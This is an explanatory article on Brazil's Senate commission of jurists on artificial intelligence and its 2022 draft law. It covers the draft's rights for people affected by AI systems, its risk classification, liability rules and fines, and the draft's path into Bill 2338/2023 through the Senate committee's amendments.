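# Brazil's Senate commission of jurists on artificial intelligence (CJSUBIA) and its 2022 draft law

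## Why the Senate appointed a commission of jurists, and who sat on it

Brazil's Senate commission of jurists on artificial intelligence (AI), known by its Portuguese acronym CJSUBIA, was a group of 18 legal experts that worked from March to December 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed them to write a text that could replace three AI bills already before Congress. Their report of about 900 pages included a draft law of 45 articles, which became the basis of Bill 2338/2023.

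### The three earlier bills

The oldest of the three bills came from the Senate itself. In September 2019 Styvenson Valentim, a senator for the state of Rio Grande do Norte, proposed *Bill of Law No. 5051 of 2019* (Valentim, 2019), which had seven short articles. It would have required automated decision systems to be "always auxiliary" to human decision-making, with supervision to match the gravity of the decision. The system's supervisor would have borne civil liability for any damage. The bill did not define "supervisor", so an employee who watched over a system might have been liable for a defect that the software company had built into it.

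Bill 872/2021 is even less detailed. Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, a senator for Paraíba, wanted to bring international ethical principles into Brazilian law, especially the Montreal Declaration and the recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The six articles of *Projeto de Lei N° 872, de 2021* (Vital do Rêgo, 2021) would require AI systems to respect people's autonomy, remain open to democratic scrutiny and produce traceable decisions free of discriminatory bias, but they assign no one to check compliance.

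Bill 21/2020 mattered far more than either, because it was the only one that had passed a chamber of Congress. Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará, introduced it in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 4 February 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill 21/2020 approved by House of Representatives*. Another deputy, Luísa Canziani, rewrote it. The Chamber approved her version by 413 votes to 15 on 29 September 2021, as the law firm TozziniFreire reported in *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

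The approved text, the Câmara dos Deputados' *PL 21/2020*, dated 30 September 2021, has ten articles, and much of it lists fifteen "foundations" for the use of AI and eight principles. The wording is often soft. For instance, it only recommends that developers and operators look for bias and reduce it. The deputies' substantive choices are in Article 6, which would let public authorities write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law, and only after a public consultation and a study of the rule's likely impact. Each sector's regulator would act within its own field. Liability would depend on fault unless another law provided otherwise, and a company could cite a code of conduct as a sign of compliance.

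Critics focused on what the bill left out. The Brazilian Report, a news outlet, described it as a principles-based bill without specific provisions on rights and obligations. The research institute IRIS made a similar criticism in its submission to the commission. *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) warned of violations of fundamental rights for which nobody would be accountable, and objected that the deputies had ignored the debate on algorithmic racism. The bill has no chapter on penalties and no central regulator.

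The bill would still have given people a right to know that they were talking to a chatbot. Consumers could have claimed compensation without proving fault, limited to the company's share in causing the harm. Sector regulators could have set rights and duties later. Where they found high risk, they could also have asked a company for details of its safety measures, but the bill itself set no penalty for ignoring the request.

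Bismarck defended the approach at the commission's first meeting. He told the jurists that the deputies had deliberately not tried to foresee everything AI involves, and that they wanted to set a few parameters and leave room for Brazilian universities and companies to develop patents and create wealth. The argument has some force because the technology was changing quickly, and the commission's chair conceded that morning that it was risky to answer questions nobody had yet formulated.

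The speed of the vote was criticized as much as the content. Psol, a left-wing party, was the only one to vote against, and its deputy Talíria Petrone complained of too little discussion and too few hearings, as reported in Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*. The Chamber did hold some hearings, and the commission planned to draw on them. Critics therefore overstated the problem when they said the Chamber had acted without hearings or consultations with those affected, a view that the lawyer Felipe Palhares (2022) reported in *Senado Federal instala comissão de juristas para elaborar o projeto de regulação*. Still, participants in the Senate's debates also asked for a much wider discussion, and The Brazilian Report traces the commission to senators' concern that the bill was moving too fast and was not robust enough.

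### What a substitute text can do

Pacheco asked the jurists for a draft *substitutivo*, or substitute text, rather than a new bill. A *substitutivo* replaces the full wording of one or more bills already before Congress. The jurists could not introduce the text themselves. They could only give their draft to the senators, who were free to adopt, change or ignore it.

The order in which the two chambers vote matters because the chamber where a bill starts makes the final decision in Congress on any amendments. Under Article 65 of Brazil's constitution, a bill that passes one chamber goes to the other for review. If the reviewing chamber approves it unchanged, the bill goes to the president of the republic to sign or veto. If the reviewing chamber rejects it, the bill fails. If the reviewing chamber amends it, the bill returns to the first chamber, which decides whether to accept the changes.

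Bill 21/2020 began in the Chamber of Deputies. If the Senate had passed the jurists' text as a substitute for that bill, the deputies could have rejected it and kept their own list of principles. The Senate would have made the final decision on the two senators' bills, or on a new bill introduced in the Senate. It shelved Bill 21/2020 and the two senators' bills on 10 December 2024, when it approved its version of Bill 2338/2023, according to the Senado Federal's record of *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019*, another AI bill that it shelved the same day.

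### Two precedents

In the letter that opens the commission's final report, the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the jurists cited two earlier technology laws as models. These were the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out rights and duties for internet use, and the LGPD, Brazil's 2018 general data protection law. The jurists wrote that both laws were recognized in Brazil and abroad for their content and for how citizens had taken part in drafting them. They presented their own hearings and consultations as a continuation of that practice.

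Danilo Doneda, a commission member and specialist in data protection law, had warned at the first meeting that it was tempting but dangerous to see AI regulation as the next step after the two earlier laws. The basic concepts and legal tools of those laws were well defined by the time Congress passed them, but those for AI were not. Doneda concluded that the commission should look for matters on which effective rules were urgent, possible or at least plausible, given the state of the debate.

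### The mandate and the timetable

Pacheco created the commission by Act 4/2022 of 17 February 2022. He had already used panels of outside legal experts for other subjects. Its full name was the commission of jurists "responsible for supporting the drafting of a substitute text on artificial intelligence in Brazil". The members held a preparatory meeting on 24 March and began work on 30 March, with 120 days to finish.

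Pacheco had influenza that day, so Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of reporting on the three bills, delivered his message. The minutes, the Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), list the questions Pacheco wanted explored: how new technologies affect citizenship and democracy, who is legally responsible for an event that AI causes or mediates, and how the law can counter the discriminatory and racist potential of algorithms such as those used in facial recognition.

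The members approved a work plan in three stages at that first meeting:

1. public participation, through hearings and written contributions;
2. working meetings and a seminar on experience abroad;
3. drafting and consolidation of the text.

Bruno Bioni, a commission member, pointed out that two of the three stages were for listening. The plan divided the subject into four themes: what AI is and how to regulate it, its benefits and risks, rights and duties, and accountability and enforcement. Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur, stressed that these were headings for debate, not the outline of a bill, since no bill existed yet.

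The commission needed more than its original four months, which were due to end on 12 August after a pause for the congressional recess. On 14 July, Act 12/2022 added 120 days and moved the deadline to 7 December. The jurists approved their report unanimously on 1 December and handed it to Pacheco on 6 December, one day before the deadline. The Senado Federal (2022) lists the commission as concluded on 8 December in its legislative log.

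### The members

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law, chaired the commission. At the first meeting he told his colleagues that Brazil was past hesitating over whether to regulate AI, and he cited the European Union's draft rules, which imposed heavier duties on riskier uses, as a relevant guide. When he delivered the report, he described the result as an attempt to "regulate without suffocating" (Senado Federal, *Discurso Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

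As rapporteur, Mendes drew up the work plan and presented it to the members. She taught civil law at the University of Brasília and at IDP, a private law school in the capital, and was a visiting researcher at Goethe University in Frankfurt. She opened by arguing that good regulation helps innovation because it gives investors legal certainty. She cited the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the view that a well-regulated algorithm can even help detect discrimination.

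Doneda, who had led a group of members drafting the rules on supervision and enforcement, died before the commission delivered its report, and his colleagues dedicated the report to his memory. The opening letter ends with a passage from his speech at the first meeting, where he asked the commission to keep the human being at the centre and to find rules that would encourage the adoption of AI while reducing its risks.

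Two of the other 15 members held public posts. Miriam Wimmer was a federal civil servant at the national data protection authority, and Victor Marcel Pinheiro was on the Senate's staff. Pacheco said the members came from universities, legal practice and public service, and Cueva greeted 12 of his colleagues as "professor". Seven of the 18 members were women. The members' short speeches on 30 March give a fair idea of what each brought to the work.

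| Member | Main concern at the first meeting |
|---|---|
| Ana Frazão | The trade-offs: members probably agreed on aims, but not on how to reach them |
| Bruno Bioni | Regulatory models that fit Brazil as a country of the global South |
| Fabrício da Mota Alves | The state's role in enforcement, and incentives to comply |
| Miriam Wimmer | Keeping the gains made under the LGPD; room for codes of conduct |
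| Wederson Advincula Siqueira | Did not speak |
| Claudia Lima Marques | Consumer protection and the fit with existing law |
| Juliano Maranhão | Incentives for investment as well as limits on risk |
| Thiago Sombra | Economic growth; public hearings as a check on the members' own biases |
| Georges Abboud | The state's difficulty in governing new technologies; better guidance for courts |
| Frederico Quadros D'Almeida | A clear definition of what the law would cover |
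| Victor Marcel Pinheiro | The political nature of choices that look technical |
| Estela Aranha | Rules for social and technical changes, since rules for a technology date quickly |
| Clara Iglesias Keller | Means to contest the use of AI systems; caution about self-regulation |
| Mariana Valente | AI in government, possible bans, and copyright in databases |
| Filipe Medon | Full compensation for victims, without a single liability rule for every system |

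Some of these remarks already criticized the text the Chamber had passed. Keller argued that specialists advise against self-regulation where fundamental rights are at stake, and Medon did not want a law that repeated principles from international documents without providing concrete remedies.

### Objections to the membership

The first public objection came six days after Pacheco's act, in an open letter of 23 February 2022 titled *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In it, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of 51 digital-rights groups and academic organisations, welcomed the commission but criticised its composition. The coalition wrote that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists and that Pacheco had taken no account of regional balance or of the people whom AI systems affect. It objected that all the members were lawyers, arguing that computer scientists, philosophers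 and social scientists were also needed to address opacity, discrimination and the grading of risk. It asked Pacheco to appoint more members, and asked the commission to hold diverse hearings and set up thematic groups with outside specialists.

Nobody mentioned the letter at the first meeting, but several members addressed the issues it raised. Maranhão acknowledged that the subject needed computer scientists, engineers and social scientists, and expected to hear from them at the hearings. Sombra praised the commission itself as multidisciplinary, although all 18 members were jurists. The final report lists the same members that Cueva read out in March. The jurists instead chose a broad range of speakers for the hearings, which the report describes as including people from different regions and of "multiple racial and gender identities".

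Criticism of the commission's membership continued after its work ended. In 2024 Silva and Silva, in *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil*, repeated that the 18 members included no Brazilian of African descent, although Black Brazilians are the largest part of the population. They cited the coalition's letter, so this is not independent confirmation. They added that anti-discrimination groups had made proposals at the hearings and in writing; one of the two editors, Tarcízio Silva, had spoken at a commission hearing on bias. The education charity Ação Educativa, which had signed the letter, judged in *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) that the wider range of speakers had partly solved the problem. It also recorded the complaint that the jurists, who alone could vote on the text, had not taken up a ban on facial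 recognition, which civil society groups had recommended.

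## How the draft law works

The jurists tried to combine risk-based regulation, which puts heavier duties on riskier AI systems, with rights for everyone a system affects, whatever its risk. In the letter that opens the Senado Federal's final report, they wrote that the law should protect people and also give companies enough legal certainty to innovate, and they denied that there was a trade-off between these goals. However, their text does contain trade-offs, such as letting companies keep trade secrets out of the assessments they publish.

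Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur, presented the text to her colleagues on 1 December 2022. She named three pillars, according to the transcript in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022): rights for the people affected, the grading of risk, and governance measures, which are internal procedures companies must adopt. An earlier outline, the Senado Federal's *Estrutura base do Projeto de Lei*, had seven chapters. The final draft has nine because the jurists added chapters on codes of good practice and serious incidents.

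Article 4 defines an AI system as a computer system, with varying degrees of autonomy, designed to infer how to reach a given set of objectives. The system applies machine learning, or logic and knowledge representation, to data from machines or people in order to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a virtual or real environment. The definition is broad enough to include older systems built on hand-written rules. The list of outputs omits generated text and images, so it is less clear how the definition applies to a program that generates only text or images.

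A bank's credit-scoring system easily fits the definition. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict whether an applicant will repay, then uses the score to approve or refuse personal loans. The bank is the provider, because it developed the system for a service under its own name, and also the operator, because it uses the system. If it had bought a finished product from a software company, that company would be the provider and the bank only the operator. Mendes explained that some other documents call the operator a "user", but that Brazilians would take this word to mean the consumer.

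### The loan applicant's rights

Article 7 would require the bank to tell people, before they apply, that the process is automated, what the system does and how the result could affect them. The bank would also have to disclose the categories of personal data involved, the role its staff play, and its measures for security, accuracy and non-discrimination. The same article would require notice to anyone exposed to a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits.

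If a bank used an AI system in refusing a loan, the applicant could ask for an explanation under Article 8. The bank would have 15 days to give one, free of charge and in language the applicant could understand, and could take another 15 days if the case was complex. It would have to explain the system's logic and how far the system contributed to the decision. It would also have to disclose the data and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion in the applicant's case.

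Brazilians already had some of these rights. Article 20 of the LGPD, the data protection law, lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, and it expressly includes decisions about their credit profile. The company must explain its criteria on request, subject to trade secrets, but does not have to have a person carry out the review (Câmara dos Deputados, 2018). A bank could argue that the article no longer applies once an employee signs off on the score. The jurists wanted to cover partly automated decisions too, and their draft also includes recommendations and predictions.

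The draft law is less clear about trade secrets. Article 8 has no exception for them, but Article 20, which deals with high-risk systems, requires companies to help people interpret a result only as far as industrial and commercial secrecy allows. A bank that wanted to hide its weights from an applicant relying on Article 8 would cite Article 20.

Under Articles 9 and 10, a person can contest a decision and ask for human review if it has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests, whatever the system's risk category. A refused loan would usually qualify. The applicant could then have wrong or outdated data corrected, and could also challenge what the bank inferred from correct data. Article 9 covers inferences that rely on unsuitable data or statistically unreliable methods, or that take too little account of the individual. If the bank had marked the applicant down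 because neighbours defaulted, the applicant might win on that last ground.

The right to human review has a weak point, because the bank could refuse it by proving that human review was impossible. The bank would then have to re-examine the decision in some other effective way, taking the applicant's arguments into account, and repair any damage. The jurists did not define "impossible", so a lender that handles thousands of applications an hour might cite volume or cost. On a strict reading that argument should fail, since a bank employs people who can read a loan file. Article 11, which has no such exception, requires a human to make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or where life or physical safety is at risk, but few loan refusals would meet that test.

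Article 12 applies to every AI system and bans uses that may lead to direct or indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion puts a group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. In lending, a postcode can be such a criterion because it can stand in for race. The jurists wrote that they took their definitions of discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil adopted in 2022 with the rank of a constitutional amendment.

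The protected characteristics also include socioeconomic class, which is awkward for a lender because income is an obvious input to a credit score. The bank would have to rely on the exception for distinctions with a demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate aim, for example by showing that income predicts repayment. Applicants could enforce all these rights before the authorities or in court, alone or as a group (Article 6).

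### Classifying the system

Before using the model, the bank would have to classify its risk, a preliminary assessment that Article 13 assigns to the provider. Mendes called it simple because the provider only has to check whether the system is on the high-risk list. But the provider has an interest in finding that it is not. A private company that reaches this conclusion must keep a record but need not send it to the authority or publish it. The authority can reclassify the system after giving notice, and can punish a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment, but it would first have to learn of the problem.

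The draft has two special categories, excessive risk and high risk. Article 14 bans three uses as excessive risks:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to act in ways harmful to their health or safety, or contrary to the foundations of the law;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as those linked to age or disability, to the same effect;
- social scoring by public bodies, meaning a universal score based on people's behaviour or personality that affects their access to goods, services and public policies.

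Mendes saw little new in the ban on manipulation, since the Consumer Protection Code already prohibits similar practices. The ban on social scoring covers only public bodies, so a bank could build a universal score from its customers' social behaviour and sell it to landlords without breaching Article 14, although the rules on discrimination would still apply. The ban also covers only scoring that is "illegitimate or disproportionate", so a government could defend its own system as legitimate and proportionate.

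Live biometric identification, such as a network of street cameras that recognises faces, has its own rule. Under Article 15, police could use it continuously in publicly accessible spaces only if Congress passed a specific federal law and a judge gave authorisation in connection with an individual criminal case. Even then, they could use it only to:

- pursue crimes with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years;
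- look for crime victims or missing people;
- respond to a crime in progress.

The federal law would also have to require an official to check each match before acting on it. In effect, this use is banned until Congress passes such a law. Mendes defended the concern behind this rule at a Senate hearing on 17 October 2023, citing a survey by Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial monitoring were Black (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). The conditions are hard to apply to a crime in progress, because police would rarely have time to find a judge. Article 15 also covers only public security, so a shopping centre that scanned faces would come under the high-risk rules instead.

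Article 17 lists 14 high-risk purposes:

1. safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity;
2. education and training, including admissions and the assessment of students;
3. hiring, promotion, dismissal and the management of workers;
4. access to essential public and private services, including welfare;
5. individuals' credit ratings and capacity to take on debt;
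6. the dispatch of emergency services;
7. the administration of justice;
8. autonomous vehicles that could injure people;
9. health care, including help with diagnosis;
10. biometric identification;
11. criminal investigation and public security, especially predictions of who will offend;
12. searches of large datasets for hidden patterns in crimes;
13. investigations by administrative authorities that weigh evidence or predict offences by profiling;
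14. migration and border control.

The bank's model is therefore high-risk. The entry on credit covers only individuals, so a model that scored companies would not be high-risk on this ground. The classification depends on what a system is for. Bruno Bioni, who had coordinated one of the commission's drafting subgroups, explained at the same 2023 hearing that the same technology might filter CVs or run a website's chatbot, but only filtering CVs can keep someone out of work. Mendes contrasted credit scoring with a system that classifies pictures of animals.

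Under Article 18, the authority could add new uses to either category if they met at least one of nine criteria. These include large scale, harm that is hard to reverse, effects on a vulnerable group and low transparency. Some are very loose, such as one met whenever a system could negatively affect someone's use of a service. The authority could ban a use that Congress had never considered, but it would first have to consult the sector's regulator and the public, hold a hearing and study the likely impact of the change. Bioni argued that involving companies, civil society and academics made it harder for any one interest to capture the process.

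The draft devotes only one paragraph (Article 13, paragraph 1) to general-purpose systems, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must include the "indicated" purposes or applications in the preliminary assessment. If a company offered a language model for drafting letters and a bank used it to judge loan applicants, the company could say it had never indicated that purpose. If the bank had adapted the model, it might count as the provider of a new system, but the draft does not settle how much adaptation that would take. Juliano Maranhão, another commission member, told the 2023 hearing that such models had changed the market. Some firms supply computing power and data, others build or adapt large models, and others only apply them. The draft's two roles of provider and operator do not match these stages well.

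### The duties that follow

Article 19 covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. Providers and operators must be open about their use of AI, manage data to limit bias, protect personal data, keep training and test data properly organised, and secure the system. These duties last from the first design until the system is withdrawn.

Article 20 adds requirements for high-risk systems. The bank would have to document how it built the model and why, log its operation automatically, test its accuracy and robustness, and check whether its data misrepresented any group. It would also need an "inclusive" development team, which the jurists did not define. The staff who supervised the model would have to understand its limits and know that people tend to trust automated results too much. They would also need the power to overrule a score or stop the system.

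Article 21 sets further duties for public bodies. Mendes said the commission had debated a whole chapter on them before settling on this single provision. A government agency would have to hold a public consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system, and record who used it and for what purpose. It would also have to publish preliminary assessments of all its AI systems, including low-risk ones. If it could not eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in the impact assessment, it would have to stop using the system, a requirement the draft does not place on a private bank.

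The algorithmic impact assessment is the main duty for high-risk systems (Articles 22 to 26). It has four steps:

1. preparation;
2. identifying the risks;
3. reducing them;
4. monitoring.

For the credit model, the assessors would have to estimate how many people a faulty score could harm and how badly, describe the model's benefits and logic, and report their tests for discrimination. They would then have to describe the remedies and justify any remaining risk. If a system could do irreversible harm, they would have to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. They would need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and would have to work independently, but they could be the bank's own employees unless the authority required outside assessors.

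The bank would send the assessment to the authority but would not have to wait for approval. Thiago Sombra, also a member, described this to senators as co-regulation, in which the company judges its own system within limits set by law. The bank would have to update the assessment throughout the system's life and immediately warn the authority and the people affected if it discovered an unexpected risk. It would publish the conclusions, apart from trade secrets.

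Article 25 requires the bank to consult interested parties when it updates the assessment. For the first assessment, when the model would be easiest to change, the bank must consult them only if the authority requires it. The draft also places the duty to carry out the assessment on "AI actors", which include both providers and operators, without dividing the work between them. This would matter to a bank that bought its model and could not inspect how it worked.

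### Paying for damage

Article 27 requires a provider or operator that causes damage to repair it in full, however autonomous the system was. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability is strict, so the victim need not show fault, and each company is liable according to its part in the damage. For other systems, the draft law presumes the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Under Article 28, a company is not liable if it proves that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it. It is also not liable if the victim or a third party was solely responsible, or if an external event beyond its control caused the damage.

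Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor who had spoken at the commission's hearing on liability, defends this design as a system of incentives in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (2026). She argues that it pushed companies to assess risks, document decisions and take precautions to avoid or reduce their liability. Her argument is most convincing for lower-risk systems, where good records could help a company disprove fault. The bank would be strictly liable, and records of careful work would not by themselves free it from paying for the damage, so its incentive would be to prevent it.

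Strict liability still leaves the victim to prove that the system caused the damage. The draft expressly reverses the burden of proof only for systems that are not high-risk. Mulholland gives the example of a credit system that keeps refusing loans to people of a certain ethnic origin. Each refusal may look like a small injury, and the pattern appears only across many cases. The draft covers collective damage and allows group claims, which would suit such a case better than a single applicant's lawsuit.

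Article 29 preserves the Consumer Protection Code. Mendes noted that the Code makes companies strictly and jointly liable, so a person applying for an ordinary personal loan could claim full compensation from the bank for an error, even if a software company had contributed to it. The draft's own liability rules would matter more outside consumer relations, for example to a job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's system.

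### The authority and the fines

The jurists left the choice of regulator to the executive branch (Article 32). Mendes said the law needed a central authority to receive the impact assessments, update the high-risk list and check that companies met their duties. This authority would work with each sector's regulators, which for the bank would include the Central Bank.

Leaving the regulator unnamed is a serious weakness because the regulator would decide how soon companies must report incidents, how often they must update assessments and how to calculate fines. The law would take effect one year after publication (Article 45), but the draft sets no deadline for choosing the regulator. It also does not require the regulator to be independent of the government, even though the regulator would supervise public bodies.

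Under Article 31, companies would have to report serious incidents to the authority, including threats to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure and grave violations of fundamental rights. If a bank found that its model had been rejecting qualified Black applicants for months, it would probably have to report it. The authority could then order the bank to reverse or limit the effects.

Article 36 would limit a private company's fine to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes, with a cap of R$50 million per infringement. A bank with revenue of R$1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to R$20 million. For a bank with revenue of R$10 billion, 2% would be R$200 million, but the cap would reduce it to R$50 million, or 0.5% of revenue. The cap only affects companies with revenue above R$2.5 billion, so it favours the largest ones.

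Besides fines, the authority could issue a warning, publicise the infringement, forbid the use of certain databases, or suspend the system temporarily or permanently. For a large bank, losing its credit model could cost far more than R$50 million. When setting a penalty, the authority would consider the company's good faith, cooperation and internal safeguards. Joining a voluntary code of good practice could count as a sign of good faith (Article 30). A company that used a banned system would face at least a fine and the suspension of some or all of its activities.

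### Room for innovation

Articles 38 to 41 allow regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products or uses. The bank could apply to test a new scoring method if it showed what was innovative about the method, what improvement it expected and what it would do when the trial ended. It would remain liable for any harm to applicants during the test.

Article 42 creates a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. Research and journalism organisations, museums, archives and libraries could copy works for this purpose if they:

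- did not aim simply to reproduce or display the work;
- used no more than they needed;
- did not unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests;
- did not compete with the normal exploitation of the work.

Others, including companies, could do the same for "analytical activities" if they had lawful access and did not communicate the works to the public. A bank could probably mine news articles for signs of economic trouble on these terms. It is much less certain that a company could train a system to write new articles, since the jurists' opening letter excludes mining for "expressive" purposes. Mining personal data, such as the bank's customer records, would remain subject to the LGPD.

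Article 43 would create a public database of high-risk AI, with the published parts of the impact assessments. A rejected loan applicant could look up the bank's model there and read which risks the bank had accepted.

### What the jurists left out

Just after the vote on 1 December 2022, Maranhão explained what the draft left out. The commission had concentrated on the relations between providers, operators, users and the people affected. It had not covered AI's impact on the environment and employment, or ways to direct investment and public-private partnerships towards AI. Maranhão expected public policy, Brazil's national AI strategy and possibly later regulation to deal with these subjects.

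The draft addresses the environment and labour in part. Article 2 lists environmental protection and respect for labour rights among the law's foundations. The draft also requires companies to report serious environmental damage and classifies hiring software as high-risk. But it would not require the bank to measure the electricity its model consumed, or to do anything for loan officers the model replaced.

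Maranhão told senators in 2023 that the commission had considered rules to encourage investment but left them out of the text. He suggested more flexible public contracts for AI, money from existing public funds, and easier cooperation between universities and industry. The sandboxes were the draft's only step in that direction, and Maranhão wanted the Senate to go further so that Brazil could build its own large AI models instead of only applying foreign ones.

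## How the report became Bill 2338/2023, and what happened to it

The jurists met for the last time on 6 December 2022, five days after approving their report. The 25-minute meeting consisted mostly of thanks. Mendes told her colleagues that reaching unanimity had been hard work, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of the meeting. Claudia Lima Marques said the members had spoken little in public and had done far more in their internal meetings. Outsiders can therefore read what the commission heard and decided, but can learn little about how its members settled their differences. Fabrício da Mota Alves described the text as an average of their positions. Thiago Sombra called it a starting point that Congress would have to debate and amend.

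### A new bill instead of an amendment

On 8 December the Senate sent the report for publication and ordered it attached to the three bills that Pacheco had asked the jurists to replace. A senator could then have proposed the draft as a substitute for those bills, as envisaged in the commission's mandate. Instead, Pacheco introduced his own bill on 3 May 2023.

*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) kept the core of the jurists' draft law. The definitions, rights and risk rules in Articles 4 to 18 have the same numbering and no substantive changes. The bill keeps the 15-day deadline for an explanation, the three bans, the 14 high-risk purposes and the nine criteria for adding to them. It also keeps the draft's gaps, such as the exception to human review and the limit of the social-scoring ban to public bodies.

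Starting a new bill in the Senate gave the final decision on amendments to senators instead of the deputies, who would have had it with Bill 21/2020. The Senate sent the new bill to the Chamber of Deputies "for review" under Article 65 of the constitution, according to the official log of its progress, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The deputies can still reject the bill.

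### Objections to the text

The bill's wording is some evidence that the jurists copied from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. Both texts ban subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities. The proposal's list of high-risk uses included police software that searches large, complex datasets for unknown patterns, and Article 17 of the bill describes this software in almost the same words. Parts of Articles 17 and 18 also call an individual a *pessoa singular*, the usual legal term in Portugal, although the bill elsewhere uses the Brazilian term, *pessoa natural*.

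At the commission's last meeting, Bruno Bioni said the report put views from the global North and South on an equal footing, and Filipe Medon thought Brazil could become a reference for the South. They have a good case on individual rights, though the bill's high-risk list is much less original. The bill gives people rights to an explanation and to human review, which the European proposal did not, and these rights apply beyond the high-risk list.

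The list of high-risk uses is also relevant to another objection, that the law would burden companies. Its entry on health covers "applications in the area of health", including diagnostic aids, and sets no minimum level of danger. On a plain reading, a program that only books hospital appointments would be high-risk and would need an algorithmic impact assessment. Article 18 lets the authority add uses to the list but does not mention removing any, so exempting such a program might require Congress to change the law.

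When the commission delivered its report, Bioni answered the general complaint by arguing that a law could protect people and still give companies predictable rules, and that much of the text dealt with governance tools that could help innovation. This is a fair answer for a bank that wants to know how a regulator will judge its credit model, but a weaker one for the supplier of the appointment program, who would have to pay for an assessment of a system that poses little danger.

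A longer list also applies strict liability to more systems. Article 17 includes software that divides tasks among workers, so a company that used such software to assign shifts would have to pay for any damage it caused them, even if the company had tested it carefully. Caitlin Mulholland defends the liability rules as an incentive to take precautions, and her argument applies reasonably well here because the company, unlike its workers, can test the software. The case for strict liability is weaker where a listed system is unlikely to hurt anyone. A shorter list would leave out such systems without requiring victims of dangerous ones to prove fault.

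Civil society groups wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, while the jurists allowed exceptions and relied on an official to catch false matches. Alessandro Vieira, a senator for Sergipe, later proposed an amendment calling for "caution and discretion" when officers approach the person the system has recognised. The amendment would help someone whom both the software and the official had misidentified, but it would not reduce surveillance.

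Authors, musicians and publishers objected to the treatment of copyright. In April 2024 a group that included Brazil's bar association, the newspaper association ANJ and the music royalty collector ECAD asked the Senate to add protection for creators and performers. The jurists had addressed part of the complaint in their opening letter by excluding expressive purposes from the exception for text and data mining. But an artist would still have had to show the purpose for which a company had mined the work.

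### The senators rewrite the text

On 16 August 2023 the Senate joined Pacheco's bill to the other AI bills and sent them to the CTIA, a temporary committee of senators on AI. Eduardo Gomes, who had been rapporteur for the three earlier bills in 2022, became the committee's rapporteur a week later. The committee's first hearing, on 17 October, was about the jurists' report, and five of the jurists came to explain it: Mendes, Alves, Sombra, Bioni and Juliano Maranhão. Two other former members of the jurists' commission spoke at other hearings that month. Miriam Wimmer spoke for the data protection authority, where she was a director, and Estela Aranha spoke as an adviser at the Ministry of Justice.

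The committee held ten hearings in just over two weeks, then four more between July and September 2024. Many speakers at the later hearings represented business. Five of the seven speakers on risk categories on 1 July came from trade associations, a start-up or the industry confederation CNI. The next day's panel was more mixed, with speakers from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Reporters Without Borders and the trade union federation CUT. On 3 July the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat appeared on the same panel as representatives of Google and the banking federation.

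In November 2023, Marcos Pontes, a senator for São Paulo, had proposed an amendment with an entirely different text. By December 2024 the committee had received 198 numbered amendments. It accepted 27 in full and another 57, including Pontes's, in part. The Senado Federal log gives the subjects of some early amendments, which show where senators wanted to go further than the jurists or in another direction.

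| Amendment | Senator | Subject | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vanderlan Cardoso | Labels on audiovisual material made with AI | Accepted |
| 8 | Alessandro Vieira | Ban on development, distribution and application | Accepted |
| 14 | Alessandro Vieira | Coverage of generative AI | Accepted |
| 19 | Alessandro Vieira | Training for workers | Accepted |
| 5 | Vanderlan Cardoso | Incentives for AI research and professional training | Accepted in part |
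| 7 | Alessandro Vieira | Children and adolescents | Accepted in part |
| 10 | Alessandro Vieira | How to approach a person the system has recognised | Accepted in part |
| 15 | Alessandro Vieira | Legal duties of developers | Accepted in part |
| 6 | Vanderlan Cardoso | Higher penalties for defamation and similar crimes committed with AI | Rejected |
| 9 | Alessandro Vieira | Ranking people by behaviour and attributes | Rejected |
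| 12 | Alessandro Vieira | Risks that nobody can reduce | Rejected |

The committee could reject an amendment and still address its subject in other words in the final text. Senators filled some of the draft's gaps, such as those on generative AI and employment, through the accepted amendments.

Gomes presented seven versions of his report between June and December 2024, two of them on the same day, and changed some of his decisions late. On 28 November he recommended accepting in full Vieira's amendment on developers' duties, but did not accept the one on generative AI. By 3 December he had accepted the second amendment and recommended accepting only part of the first. Senators filed 47 amendments on 2 December, just before a meeting at which the committee was due to vote. The committee postponed the meeting and approved the text on 5 December.

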